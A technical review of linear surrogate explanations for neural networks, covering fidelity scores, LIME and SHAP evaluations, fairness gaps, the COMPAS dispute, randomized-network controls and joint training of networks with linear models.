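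Eshbaugh's broader conclusion, that high fidelity does not make a mimic as accurate as its network, still holds after the correction. It is less of a discovery than the paper suggests, because it has to be true of any network that beats linear regression. On the same rows, a linear mimic can't be more accurate than the regression fitted to the labels, which is by definition the most accurate linear model. Any accuracy the network has beyond that comes from its nonlinear part, which the mimic leaves out.

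This seriously limits the explanation, because the missing part is the reason for using the network. If an insurer's network predicts better than a regression because it has learned that smoking raises costs more for older customers than for younger ones, a linear mimic won't show that.

Fidelity was also largely predictable from the accuracies. If a network has learned the average label for every combination of inputs, its linear part is the same as the linear part of the labels. The mimic's fidelity is then

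fidelity = accuracy of the outcome model / accuracy of the network

The last two columns of the table differ by at most about 0.03, so Eshbaugh's fidelity scores add little to the accuracies. The formula also means that a linear mimic of a well-trained network scores highest when the network improves least on a plain regression. A fidelity of 0.99 implies that the network explains only about 1 per cent more variance than the regression does.

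A high fidelity score also doesn't show that fitting the mimic to the network made any difference. On the insurance data, the mimic is almost the same as the linear model fitted to the labels, so that model would also have had a fidelity of about 0.92. When the label-fitted model is the baseline in Burger's formula, the mimic's skill is roughly 0.04 on concrete and housing and almost zero on insurance.

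### The same surrogate on different inputs

On the artificial data, fidelity was slightly below zero. The score is near zero because the curve is symmetric, so the trend for positive x cancels the trend for negative x. Eshbaugh instead attributes it to a lack of locally linear regions, but the curve has several. For a network that has learned x sin(x) perfectly, a linear mimic has a fidelity of 0 when fitted and scored on x between −4 and 4, but 0.99 when fitted and scored on x between 0 and 2. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to compute it.

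Burger measured how much a local surrogate's score can vary within its own neighbourhood. The network had two hidden layers of 50 nodes and separated two interlocking half-moons of points. Burger picked 50 places where the network gave each class a probability of almost exactly one half. Around each place, Burger scattered artificial cases with a standard deviation of 1 and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs for them. Burger then scored each fit on a separate set of 4,500 artificial cases.

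| Distance from the case being explained | Share of scored cases | Average squared gap in probability | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly reflects cases far from the one being explained. Close to that case, where the explanation is supposed to apply, skill was only 0.26. At the case itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The network gave these cases probabilities near 0.5, and the surrogate would typically have put them near 0.3 or 0.7. Fitting the surrogate to the network's yes-or-no decisions instead of its probabilities made almost no difference.

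Burger's test is hard because all 50 cases lie on the boundary between the classes, where a network's output tends to change fastest. The neighbourhoods are also wide, since the half-moons are only about three units across and a standard deviation of 1 covers most of the data. Local fits would probably look better away from the boundary or with narrower neighbourhoods. But people near the boundary, such as an applicant who was narrowly refused a loan, may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

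*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives a decomposition that shows how little an overall score can guarantee. Let A be the region an explanation is meant for, P(A) its share of the scored inputs, and F the average error over all of them. Then

F = P(A) × (error inside A) + (1 − P(A)) × (error outside A)

Since errors can't be negative, the error inside A is at most F / P(A). In Burger's experiment that limit is 0.054 / 0.043, or about 1.25. The squared gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the overall score gave no guarantee about the region nearest the case. An explanation that is nearly perfect inside A can also have a very large overall error. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* still minimises the overall error, because computing the error inside A exactly is intractable for the models it considers. It acknowledges that this may miss some explanations that are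 good inside A.

The inputs used for scoring may be impossible. In another experiment, Burger used five numerical columns from the Adult census records, including capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. Adding normally distributed noise to real records produced at least one impossible value in 73 per cent of the artificial records. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so the noise makes each column negative half the time and at least one negative three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between columns didn't help. A surrogate scored on such records could get a high fidelity score by matching the network on impossible inputs.

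Fitting the surrogate to real records can help. Burger used six columns from the same data, with a random forest as the black box, and compared local linear models fitted to resampled records of similar people with ones fitted to LIME's usual artificial cases. On nearby real people not used in the fitting, the average squared gap between the linear model and the forest was 0.006 with resampled records and 0.017 with LIME's cases. The comparison favours resampling because the test used real people too, and the two sets of fitting cases also differed in how widely they spread. But real people are the right test cases if the explanation is for real policyholders or patients.

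Fidelity doesn't show which of several surrogates to believe. When Burger shuffled the columns of the resampled records, the average gap barely changed, but the input with the largest coefficient changed in 16 to 20 per cent of the explanations. Drawing a new sample alone changed it in 8 per cent.

### Gaps between groups of people

Insurers and hospitals usually report one fidelity score for everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether such a score holds equally for different groups. They compared men with women in two datasets, one on deaths in intensive care and the other, Adult, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They compared racial groups in two more, one on law students and the bar exam and the other on reoffending. The surrogates included LIME, sums of curves and small decision trees, and the black boxes were neural networks and logistic regressions.

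Some of the gaps were large. LIME's agreement rate with the network trained on the bar exam data was 21 percentage points below the average for the worst-served racial group. The shortfall was 13.5 points for a single sum of curves fitted to the whole network and 11.5 points for a decision tree. On Adult, LIME's agreement rates for men and women differed by 21 points. On the intensive-care and reoffending data, the gaps were under 3 points for every surrogate of a network, so the size of the gap needs checking in each case.

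The group with the worse explanations can be the majority. On the Adult dataset, the worse-served sex was 7 points below the overall average and 21 points below the other sex. Those gaps are possible only if the worse-served sex makes up about two-thirds of the data. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so they appear to be the worse-served group.

Part of that gap may come from how the agreement rate works. Fewer women than men in Adult earn over $50,000, so a network will tend to give women the same answer more often, which makes its answers easier for a surrogate to match. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how well the surrogate ranked people by the network's decision, using the area under the curve (AUC), which depends less on how common each class is. By that measure, the gap between men and women was 3 points instead of 21. They acknowledge that unequal class balance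 may be an important cause and leave it to future work.

The choice of measure can also make a remedy look better than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam network to treat racial groups more alike, then fitted a new decision tree to it. The average difference between groups in how often the tree agreed with the network fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the difference in AUC, which measures how well the tree ranks people, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

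Balagopalan and colleagues changed how they trained the surrogate, with mixed results. For LIME, they fitted each local model twice, the second time giving more weight to the cases the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps for networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some of them. For decision trees, they trained the surrogate on equal numbers from each group, which didn't help on most datasets and made one gap considerably larger.

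These gaps are a particular problem when an auditor uses the surrogate to judge whether the network is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate misstates the difference between the network's average predictions for two groups by exactly the difference between its own average errors for those groups. If a network gives men and women the same average premium, but the surrogate's premiums are on average $50 too high for men and $30 too low for women, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network charges men $80 more on average.

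When the output is a number and the surrogate is linear, including a column for group membership in the regression prevents this mistake. Least squares then makes the surrogate's average error within each group zero on the rows used for fitting, so its average for each group matches the network's exactly. Its errors for individual men and women may still be large, and larger for one group than the other, so the auditor should also report the typical size of the error for each group.

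There is little evidence on how much harm these gaps do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a network and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the quality of decisions between male and female applicants. They based their assumptions about the officer's behaviour on earlier studies of a different task, and they say that tests with real users are needed.

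### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

All the scores so far apply to fitted surrogates, but many popular explanations are just charts or lists of numbers. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose scoring these by turning them into predictors. If a chart accurately shows how each input affects the output, a reader should be able to look up each input's effect for a new case, add the effects and come close to the model's prediction.

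They tested four methods. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) each give one curve per input. ALE builds its curve from small changes in the model's output within narrow ranges of the input, which avoids feeding the model unrealistic combinations. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Neither SHAP nor LIME, the fourth method, produces a curve, so Selbæk and Hammer made one:

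1. Compute the contribution of each input to the prediction for many training cases. For LIME, this is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean.
2. Sort the cases by the value of the input and divide them into up to 20 bins.
3. Average the contributions within each bin and join the averages with straight lines.

The predictor is then the sum of the curves plus a constant:

g(x) = c₀ + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

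Only the constant in this score is fitted to the network's predictions. The score measures how much of the network's behaviour a given explanation already conveys, whereas a fitted mimic shows how well a readable model could follow the network.

On 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, one of them a neural network, the predictors built from SHAP had an average fidelity of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Selbæk and Hammer also shuffled the values within each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong input values. SHAP's score fell to −0.42 and the others also fell below zero, so a predictor needs real information about the black box to score well here. LIME scored low partly because its fitting method shrinks the coefficients. Allowing one multiplier per curve raised its score to 0.76.

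They also scored the predictors against the true classes, using AUC. The averages were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Sum of curves fitted to the labels | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the labels | 0.883 |
| Built from ALE | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

This is some of the better evidence for explaining black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that people should use readable models instead. Selbæk and Hammer reply that someone who keeps the black box gets its higher accuracy, and that the SHAP curves convey almost as much about the task as the best readable model in the comparison. They don't consider the debate settled, because it also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which a fidelity score doesn't measure.

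The argument is weaker than it looks from the AUC figures, which measure accuracy, not fidelity. SHAP's fidelity of 0.80 leaves a fifth of the variance in the black box's outputs unexplained. The linear model is also a more demanding baseline than guessing. The black box improves on the linear model's AUC by 0.034, and the SHAP predictor recovers 0.012 of that gain, or about a third. The curves therefore leave out most of what the black box adds to a linear model, as Eshbaugh's mimics did.

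Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their predictor adds up one curve per input, so describing interactions can't improve an explanation's score. They prove that, when the inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves approximates the model as well as any sum of one-input curves can, and that any remaining error comes from interactions. In that case, explaining a black box with one curve per input loses exactly as much as replacing it with a sum of such curves would.

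The proof fails when inputs are correlated. In Selbæk and Hammer's simulations with every pair of inputs correlated at 0.85, the partial dependence predictor had a fidelity of only 0.54 for the neural network, compared with 0.91 for a random forest. They suggest, but did not test, that the plots rely on combinations of inputs that almost never occur, for which a network's output can be far too high or too low. Neighbouring wavelengths in a spectrum are often correlated more strongly than 0.85, so chemists have particular reason to be wary of partial dependence plots for a network. The published averages may understate the problem, because they exclude a real dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for a support vector machine that it dominated the results.

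A high score also doesn't mean a person could use the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information over forty inputs, score well and still be useless in practice.

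## Checking whether the readable model names the inputs the network uses

A linear surrogate can match a network's output on every row of the data and still name the wrong input. Suppose a network takes two inputs and computes f = x₁², ignoring x₂, and suppose x₂ happens to equal x₁² on every row. The linear mimic is then

g(x) = 0·x₁ + 1·x₂

It has no error on any row, so its fidelity is 1, and it will stay at 1 on held-out rows from the same source. Yet all its weight is on an input that the network doesn't use. The mistake shows only when x₂ stops being the square of x₁:

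| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

A fidelity score computed on the original rows cannot distinguish this network from one that computes x₂, because both give the same outputs on all of those rows.

Perfect fidelity would be enough to show that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the network if the scored rows contained every combination of input values. If the network uses x₁, a surrogate that ignores it would fail to match the network on some of those rows, because the surrogate's output stays the same when only x₁ changes. Real tables never contain every combination, and many combinations are missing when inputs are closely related, such as neighbouring wavelengths.

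### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and people could use the explanation instead.
2. Any explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong somewhere.
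3. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. People then can't trust the explanations, so they can't trust the model either.
4. Even an explanation with almost identical outputs may use completely different inputs.

A single readable model of a whole network must err somewhere, more or less by definition, but a local explanation need not. A network built from max(0, ·) nodes is exactly linear in some region around almost any case, because no node switches on or off there. A local linear model can match the network perfectly in that region without making it redundant, though the region may be too small to be of much use.

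The 90 per cent claim is the weakest part, because the agreement rate is not the share of explanations that are right. Suppose a network predicts "yes" whenever x₁ is above 0, and a surrogate predicts "yes" whenever x₁ is above 0.25. If x₁ is standard normal, they disagree on about 10 per cent of cases, but both use x₁ every time, so the surrogate is always right about the input. The surrogate in the x₁² example is always wrong about the input, even though it agrees with the network on every case.

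Disagreements are also easy to find, since anyone with access to both models can run them on the same case. A parole board could withhold the explanation whenever the outputs differ. One prisoner in ten would then get no explanation, which is a serious failing, but the board would at least know which prisoners were affected. A bad explanation also doesn't make the network's predictions less accurate, and people can check their accuracy against the labels. Rudin's argument is stronger if trusting a model means knowing that its reasons are acceptable, because a doubtful explanation can't establish that.

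The x₁² example shows why the last step is the important one. Rudin gives another example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A surrogate could predict this model's output fairly well from race, and a defendant who took the surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model had used race. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS.

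### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether a defendant got a medium or high score instead of a low one. The inputs were race, sex, three age bands, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended in the next two years. In this report's terms, the regression is a mimic model with some unusual inputs.

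The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white defendants, was 0.477. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for the other inputs. For the separate violent crime score, the figure was 77 per cent.

A coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61, so its effect on the chance depends on the starting point. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later ones, the regression gives an 18 per cent chance of a higher score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it gives 26 per cent, which is 45 per cent more. But for someone whose chance starts at 50 per cent, the same coefficient raises it to 62 per cent, an increase of less than a quarter. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, complained that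 ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted these ratios. The 45 per cent figure is correct for that one kind of defendant, but readers could easily take it to apply to everyone.

A group of criminologists soon replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, 2016) that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The later critique by Rudin and colleagues is more useful here because it concerns what the regression can reveal about the formula. They make two main objections.

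One objection is to how ProPublica's regression handles age. In their preprint, Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. In the published version, they corrected this and instead criticised ProPublica's use of three age bands. The bands are too coarse. In the age curve that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed for the violence score, an 18-year-old gets about 0.9 points more than a 24-year-old, while the typical error of their own models is about 0.45. ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger than white ones, so the race coefficient could include some of the effect of age.

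The other objection is that an accurate model containing race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race. To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curves from the scores and predicted what was left, with and without race. The typical errors were:

| Score and inputs | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
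| General, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violence, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violence, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that race does not improve the predictions, and hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. But race lowers the error in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 3 per cent, and a small reduction in error is a poor guide to the size of the gap between groups. By a rough calculation that treats race as a two-way split, the improvement in the linear model of the general score requires an average gap of at least 0.22 points between otherwise similar defendants. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the score differs by the same amount between the ages of 20 and 24.

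The gap still doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. The data had none of the questionnaire items on work, education or drug use, and race may be standing in for them. ProPublica's own table shows that a variable can have a large, statistically significant coefficient in this regression even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Reoffending in the next two years has a coefficient of 0.686, larger than the one for race, and COMPAS can't have used it because it hadn't happened yet. The coefficient is presumably large because COMPAS uses information about risk that the other columns don't capture.

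A reasonable defence of ProPublica is that it was asking a different question. In its main article, *Machine Bias*, it told readers that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the company's scores. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables, and a regression is a sensible way to do that. Including later reoffending would be absurd in a reconstruction of the formula, but it makes sense when asking whether people who went on to behave alike had received similar scores.

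Missing inputs also matter differently to someone reconstructing the formula than to someone worried about who stays in jail. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, write that inputs absent from the data could "benevolently explain" the racial differences. Suppose the score counts unemployment against people, and unemployment is more common among Black defendants. The first person would say that the formula doesn't use race. The second may still object to the result, and a regression can't determine whether that objection is justified.

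ProPublica overstated its result when it wrote that its test "isolated the effect of race" from the other factors. The test couldn't do that with three age bands and no data on employment. Rudin goes a little too far the other way. In slides for a talk also called *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin says ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race, but doesn't mention that ProPublica had reported that race was not one of the COMPAS questions. The regression is evidence of a racial gap in the scores, of uncertain size and unknown source, but it is very weak evidence about the formula that produces them.

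Without using the regression, ProPublica also found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by this measure. This shows that such a gap can appear without race in the formula, though it doesn't make the gap acceptable.

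Northpointe replied to Rudin and colleagues but did not disclose the formula. Its representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, said that the equation in the company's guide, which shows a linear effect of age, was an informal description and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues reasonably took this as a hint that the true effect is curved. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, so their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on it now looks less secure.

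Outsiders can't be sure how many inputs COMPAS uses. Its developer, by then renamed Equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six inputs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score alone. Both counts may be right, since COMPAS combines items into scales before adding the scales up.

### Many surrogates for one network

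The COMPAS tables show two sets of models, one with race and one without, that follow the score almost equally well but imply different reasons for a defendant's score. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy on the same data. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who searched the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend most and least on race. Reporting such a range is more honest than reporting a single coefficient.

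For linear surrogates the size of the range is easy to calculate. Suppose the network computes f = x₁, and x₂ is a second input with the same variance and a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Any surrogate of the form

g(x) = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

has a fidelity of 1 − 0.02(1 − w)². Splitting the weight equally gives 0.995, and putting all of it on the unused input still gives 0.98. Ordinary least squares would find the right answer here, but PLS with one component would split the weight almost equally. An analyst who accepts any fidelity above 0.95 has no grounds for preferring one split to another.

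In Burger's experiment on real census data, surrogates with nearly the same error sometimes ranked different inputs as most important. These were local surrogates of one random forest, and there seems to be little comparable evidence for global linear surrogates of networks.

Choosing the simplest surrogate doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example about the inside of a model. A signal is either 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An account that mentions only A or only B predicts the output perfectly. The two accounts are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one, and each leaves out half of the mechanism. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. Otherwise, an interested party could choose whichever well-fitting surrogate gives the most flattering account. The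 recommendation is good, but it is harder to follow when thousands of explanations fit than when only two do.

### Testing the explanation

The most direct test is to take a real case, add an amount d to input j, leave the other inputs unchanged, and run the network again. A linear surrogate with coefficient bⱼ on that input predicts that the output will change by bⱼd. Comparing this prediction with the actual change, over many cases and several values of d, shows how far off the surrogate is. In the x₁² example, changing x₂ never changes the network's output, although the surrogate gives x₂ a coefficient of 1.

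The analyst should look at the size of the individual changes as well as their average. With f = 3x₁ + x₂x₃, the changes from raising x₂ average zero over the data, but most are not zero, so the analyst can see that the network uses x₂, which the linear surrogate left out.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes an example of this method from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays seemed to rely on the small markers that show which side of the image is left or right. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative images, and the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The random patches controlled for the effect of cutting and pasting.

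Changing an input in only one direction can miss a dependence. In the example with nodes A and B, setting A to 0 when the signal is 1 has no effect because B keeps the output at 1, but setting A to 1 when the signal is 0 changes the output. Changing one of two near-copies of an input can also have no effect, because the network can use the other copy. An analyst who finds no effect should try other cases and other directions, and then change both copies together.

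The altered cases may also be impossible. No real row in the x₁² example has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. This is a serious problem for fidelity scores but much less of one here, because if the output changes, the network's function depends on that input, even if the case could never occur. To judge how much that dependence matters for real customers or patients, the analyst should test changes that could happen, such as a driver turning 26.

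These checks require permission to run the network on altered cases. ProPublica had only old records of COMPAS scores, as did Rudin and her colleagues, which is largely why their dispute is still unresolved.

A second test works even with old records. The analyst adds a column that the network can't have used, refits the surrogate, and checks whether the column gets any weight. A real variable that is correlated with the network's inputs is a better choice than random numbers or a shuffled copy of a real column, which show only how much weight an input can get by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled inputs among its low-effort controls, and they are worth running, but they can't reveal that one input is standing in for another, because shuffling destroys the correlations that make this possible.

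Later reoffending is such a column in ProPublica's regression, which fails the test. Tan and colleagues' mimic of the Chicago police score passed a similar test. Passing is encouraging, but the result covers only the columns tried, since another unused variable might more closely match something the network does use.

The next step is to resample the data. The analyst draws rows at random with replacement until the new table is as long as the old one, refits the surrogate, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. This takes little compute because the network's outputs for those rows already exist. If the most important input changes from one refit to the next, the analyst shouldn't name one. A stable answer can still be wrong. In the x₁² example, every resample with enough distinct values gives the coefficients 0 and 1, so the confidence interval for the unused input has zero width. *The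 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that an analyst can't use better estimates of uncertainty to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

### Explaining an untrained network

The last control is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes giving the same network random weights, explaining it in the same way, and repeating this B times. If T measures how well an explanation fits, the p-value is

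p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, by fitting linear classifiers to its internal values to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The paper adds that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

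In another language model, linear fits to the initial representations of place names explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the places' locations. When randomised layers processed these representations as a control, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. Fits to the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that, which supports the claim that this model had learned something about geography.

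When the surrogate is a mimic, fidelity is probably the wrong choice for T, because a linear model may match an untrained network more closely than a trained one. Belrose and Rigg's digit network, for example, became less linear during training. Comparing coefficients makes more sense. If a chemist's surrogate selects the same wavelengths for trained and untrained networks, the selection probably reflects the correlations in the spectra and the properties of PLS. An outcome model always fails this version of the test, since its coefficients are the same for every network.

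A random network also computes a function, and a surrogate that correctly names the inputs that function depends on isn't mistaken. The control therefore tests whether the explanation reflects what the network learned. It can't replace changing the inputs directly. In the x₁² example, surrogates fitted to untrained networks would usually have coefficients other than 0 and 1, so the original surrogate would pass this control and still name the wrong input.

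### From the network to the world

When a surrogate passes these checks and names the inputs the network uses, scientists often want to conclude that the same inputs matter in nature. Oh and Jin argue that they can't, however accurate the network and however faithful the explanation. Accuracy measures how well the network's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network, but neither measures how the outcomes came about.

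A variation on the x₁² example shows this. Let x₂ be the true cause of the label, with y = x₂, and let the network compute x₁² as before. The network is perfectly accurate, but a faithful explanation of it names x₁, which has no effect on the label, while the unfaithful linear mimic names the true cause by luck. The data would look the same if x₁ were the cause.

Of the three cases Oh and Jin use in their argument, the X-ray markers are the easiest to detect. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanation was faithful throughout, but it showed reliance on the markers in the same way as reliance on the lungs, so people needed to know something about X-rays to see that the reliance on the markers was spurious.

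A false clue can also hold in all the data anyone is able to test. Oh and Jin suggest the example of how a patient is positioned, part of which had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. A network that used positioning and a network that used signs of disease could then make identical predictions on all the available patients, so more testing of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them. To get such a case, researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require some prior knowledge of medicine.

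In the final case, the network agrees with nature on every possible input. Oh and Jin point out that two such networks can work differently inside, and at most one of them can work as nature does. A scientist with the other one would have equally good evidence but a false belief about how nature works, so the evidence can't justify the belief even when it happens to be true. In their view, building causal assumptions into the network doesn't solve the problem, because the knowledge then comes from whoever made the assumptions.

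This last case is convincing about internal mechanisms but less so about inputs. If researchers can set each input in a real experiment, and the network predicts every result correctly, then changing an input in the network shows what changing it in the world would do. The researchers would then know which inputs matter without knowing the mechanism. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that this knowledge came from the experiments, and they do list interventions on the phenomenon among the kinds of outside evidence that would help. This objection makes little difference to the use of surrogates in chemistry and medicine, because hardly anyone there has such experiments.

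The explanation still has a weaker use, which is to suggest a possible cause to investigate. Oh and Jin think even this needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test the idea, because a faithful explanation can't show whether an input is promising or an accident of the data. If a fuel network relies on a wavelength that no chemist expected, a chemist could look up which compounds produce a signal there, prepare samples that differ only in one of those compounds, and measure how well the samples ignite.

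## Training the network and the linear model together

Least squares already gives the closest linear fit to a network, so when that linear surrogate follows the network badly, the remaining option is to change the network. Joint training does this by penalising differences between the network's outputs and the linear model's.

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, minimise the average over the training rows of

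α × loss(y, f(x)) + (1 − α) × (f(x) − g(x))²

The first term is the network's prediction loss and the second is its squared disagreement with the linear model. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α penalizes disagreement more heavily.

### How the penalty changes the network

At each step, training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. The linear model g appears only in the second term, so its coefficients respond to the network's outputs and never directly to the labels. It is a mimic model whose target keeps moving. The network appears in both terms. If both are squared errors, the push on its output at a given case is proportional to

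α (y − f(x)) + (1 − α)(g(x) − f(x))

The first part pulls the output towards the label and the second pulls it towards the linear model.

Joint training raises fidelity because the disagreement penalty changes the network as well as the linear model. In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) trained both models simultaneously, with and without letting the penalty update the network. When the penalty could not update the network, the average squared disagreement on California house values was 0.31, the same as when they trained the models one after the other. It was 0.014 when the penalty could update the network.

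With squared errors, plenty of data and a flexible enough network, it is possible to work out where the two pulls balance. Let m(x) be the average label for inputs x, and let L(x) be the best linear fit to the labels. For any fixed g, the best output for the network is αm(x) + (1 − α)g(x). The linear model must in turn be the best linear fit to that output. Both conditions hold only if

g(x) = L(x) and f(x) = L(x) + α(m(x) − L(x))

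So joint training keeps the network's linear trend and shrinks everything else by the factor α. For any α, the linear model is the outcome model, the regression on the labels. In this ideal case, joint training alters the network until that regression describes it, but doesn't improve the explanation at all.

In the earlier example of 3x₁ + x₂x₃, the linear mimic left out x₂ and x₃ and had a fidelity of 0.90. If the labels follow that function, joint training with α = 0.1 gives a network that computes 3x₁ + 0.1x₂x₃. The mimic still leaves out x₂ and x₃, but its fidelity rises to 0.999.

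The same algebra gives the loss in accuracy. If N is the average squared size of the nonlinear part m(x) − L(x), the disagreement is α²N and the network's extra prediction error is (1 − α)²N. At α = 0.5, the disagreement falls by three-quarters, while the network keeps three-quarters of its advantage over linear regression. That is a good trade-off, but the remaining advantage still comes entirely from the part that the linear model leaves out.

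### Results on five datasets

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos tried nine values of α on each of five datasets. The table shows each predictor's accuracy or mean squared error on test data, averaged over five runs for the networks. The squared disagreement between the network and the linear model is in brackets.

| Dataset | Linear model alone | Network trained alone | Joint, α = 0.1 | Joint, α = 0.8 |
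|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (accuracy) | 0.824 | 0.850 (0.033) | 0.836 (0.001) | 0.849 (0.021) |
| Titanic (accuracy) | 0.774 | 0.785 (0.048) | 0.764 (0.001) | 0.780 (0.026) |
| California Housing (error) | 0.410 | 0.237 (0.199) | 0.403 (0.0006) | 0.221 (0.100) |
| Car fuel economy (error) | 0.176 | 0.098 (0.093) | 0.153 (0.001) | 0.096 (0.055) |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.598 | 0.541 (0.034) | 0.569 (0.001) | 0.540 (0.056) |

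On the Adult dataset, the R² between the two models rises from 0.57 to 0.97 at α = 0.1. Accuracy falls by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than half of the network's original 2.6-point advantage over a linear model. The middle setting, α = 0.5, looks better, with an R² of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.848.

On California Housing at α = 0.1, the disagreement almost vanishes because the network has become nearly linear. Its error is 0.403, against 0.410 for the linear model. An analyst who accepts that error should use the linear model instead of the network.

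These housing figures match the algebra closely. For numerical labels, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos used a prediction loss that is roughly half the squared error when errors are small, so α = 0.1 acts like a weight of 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. The predicted disagreement is then 0.199 × 0.053², or about 0.0006, which is what they found. At α = 0.5, the predicted disagreement is 0.022, and they found 0.025.

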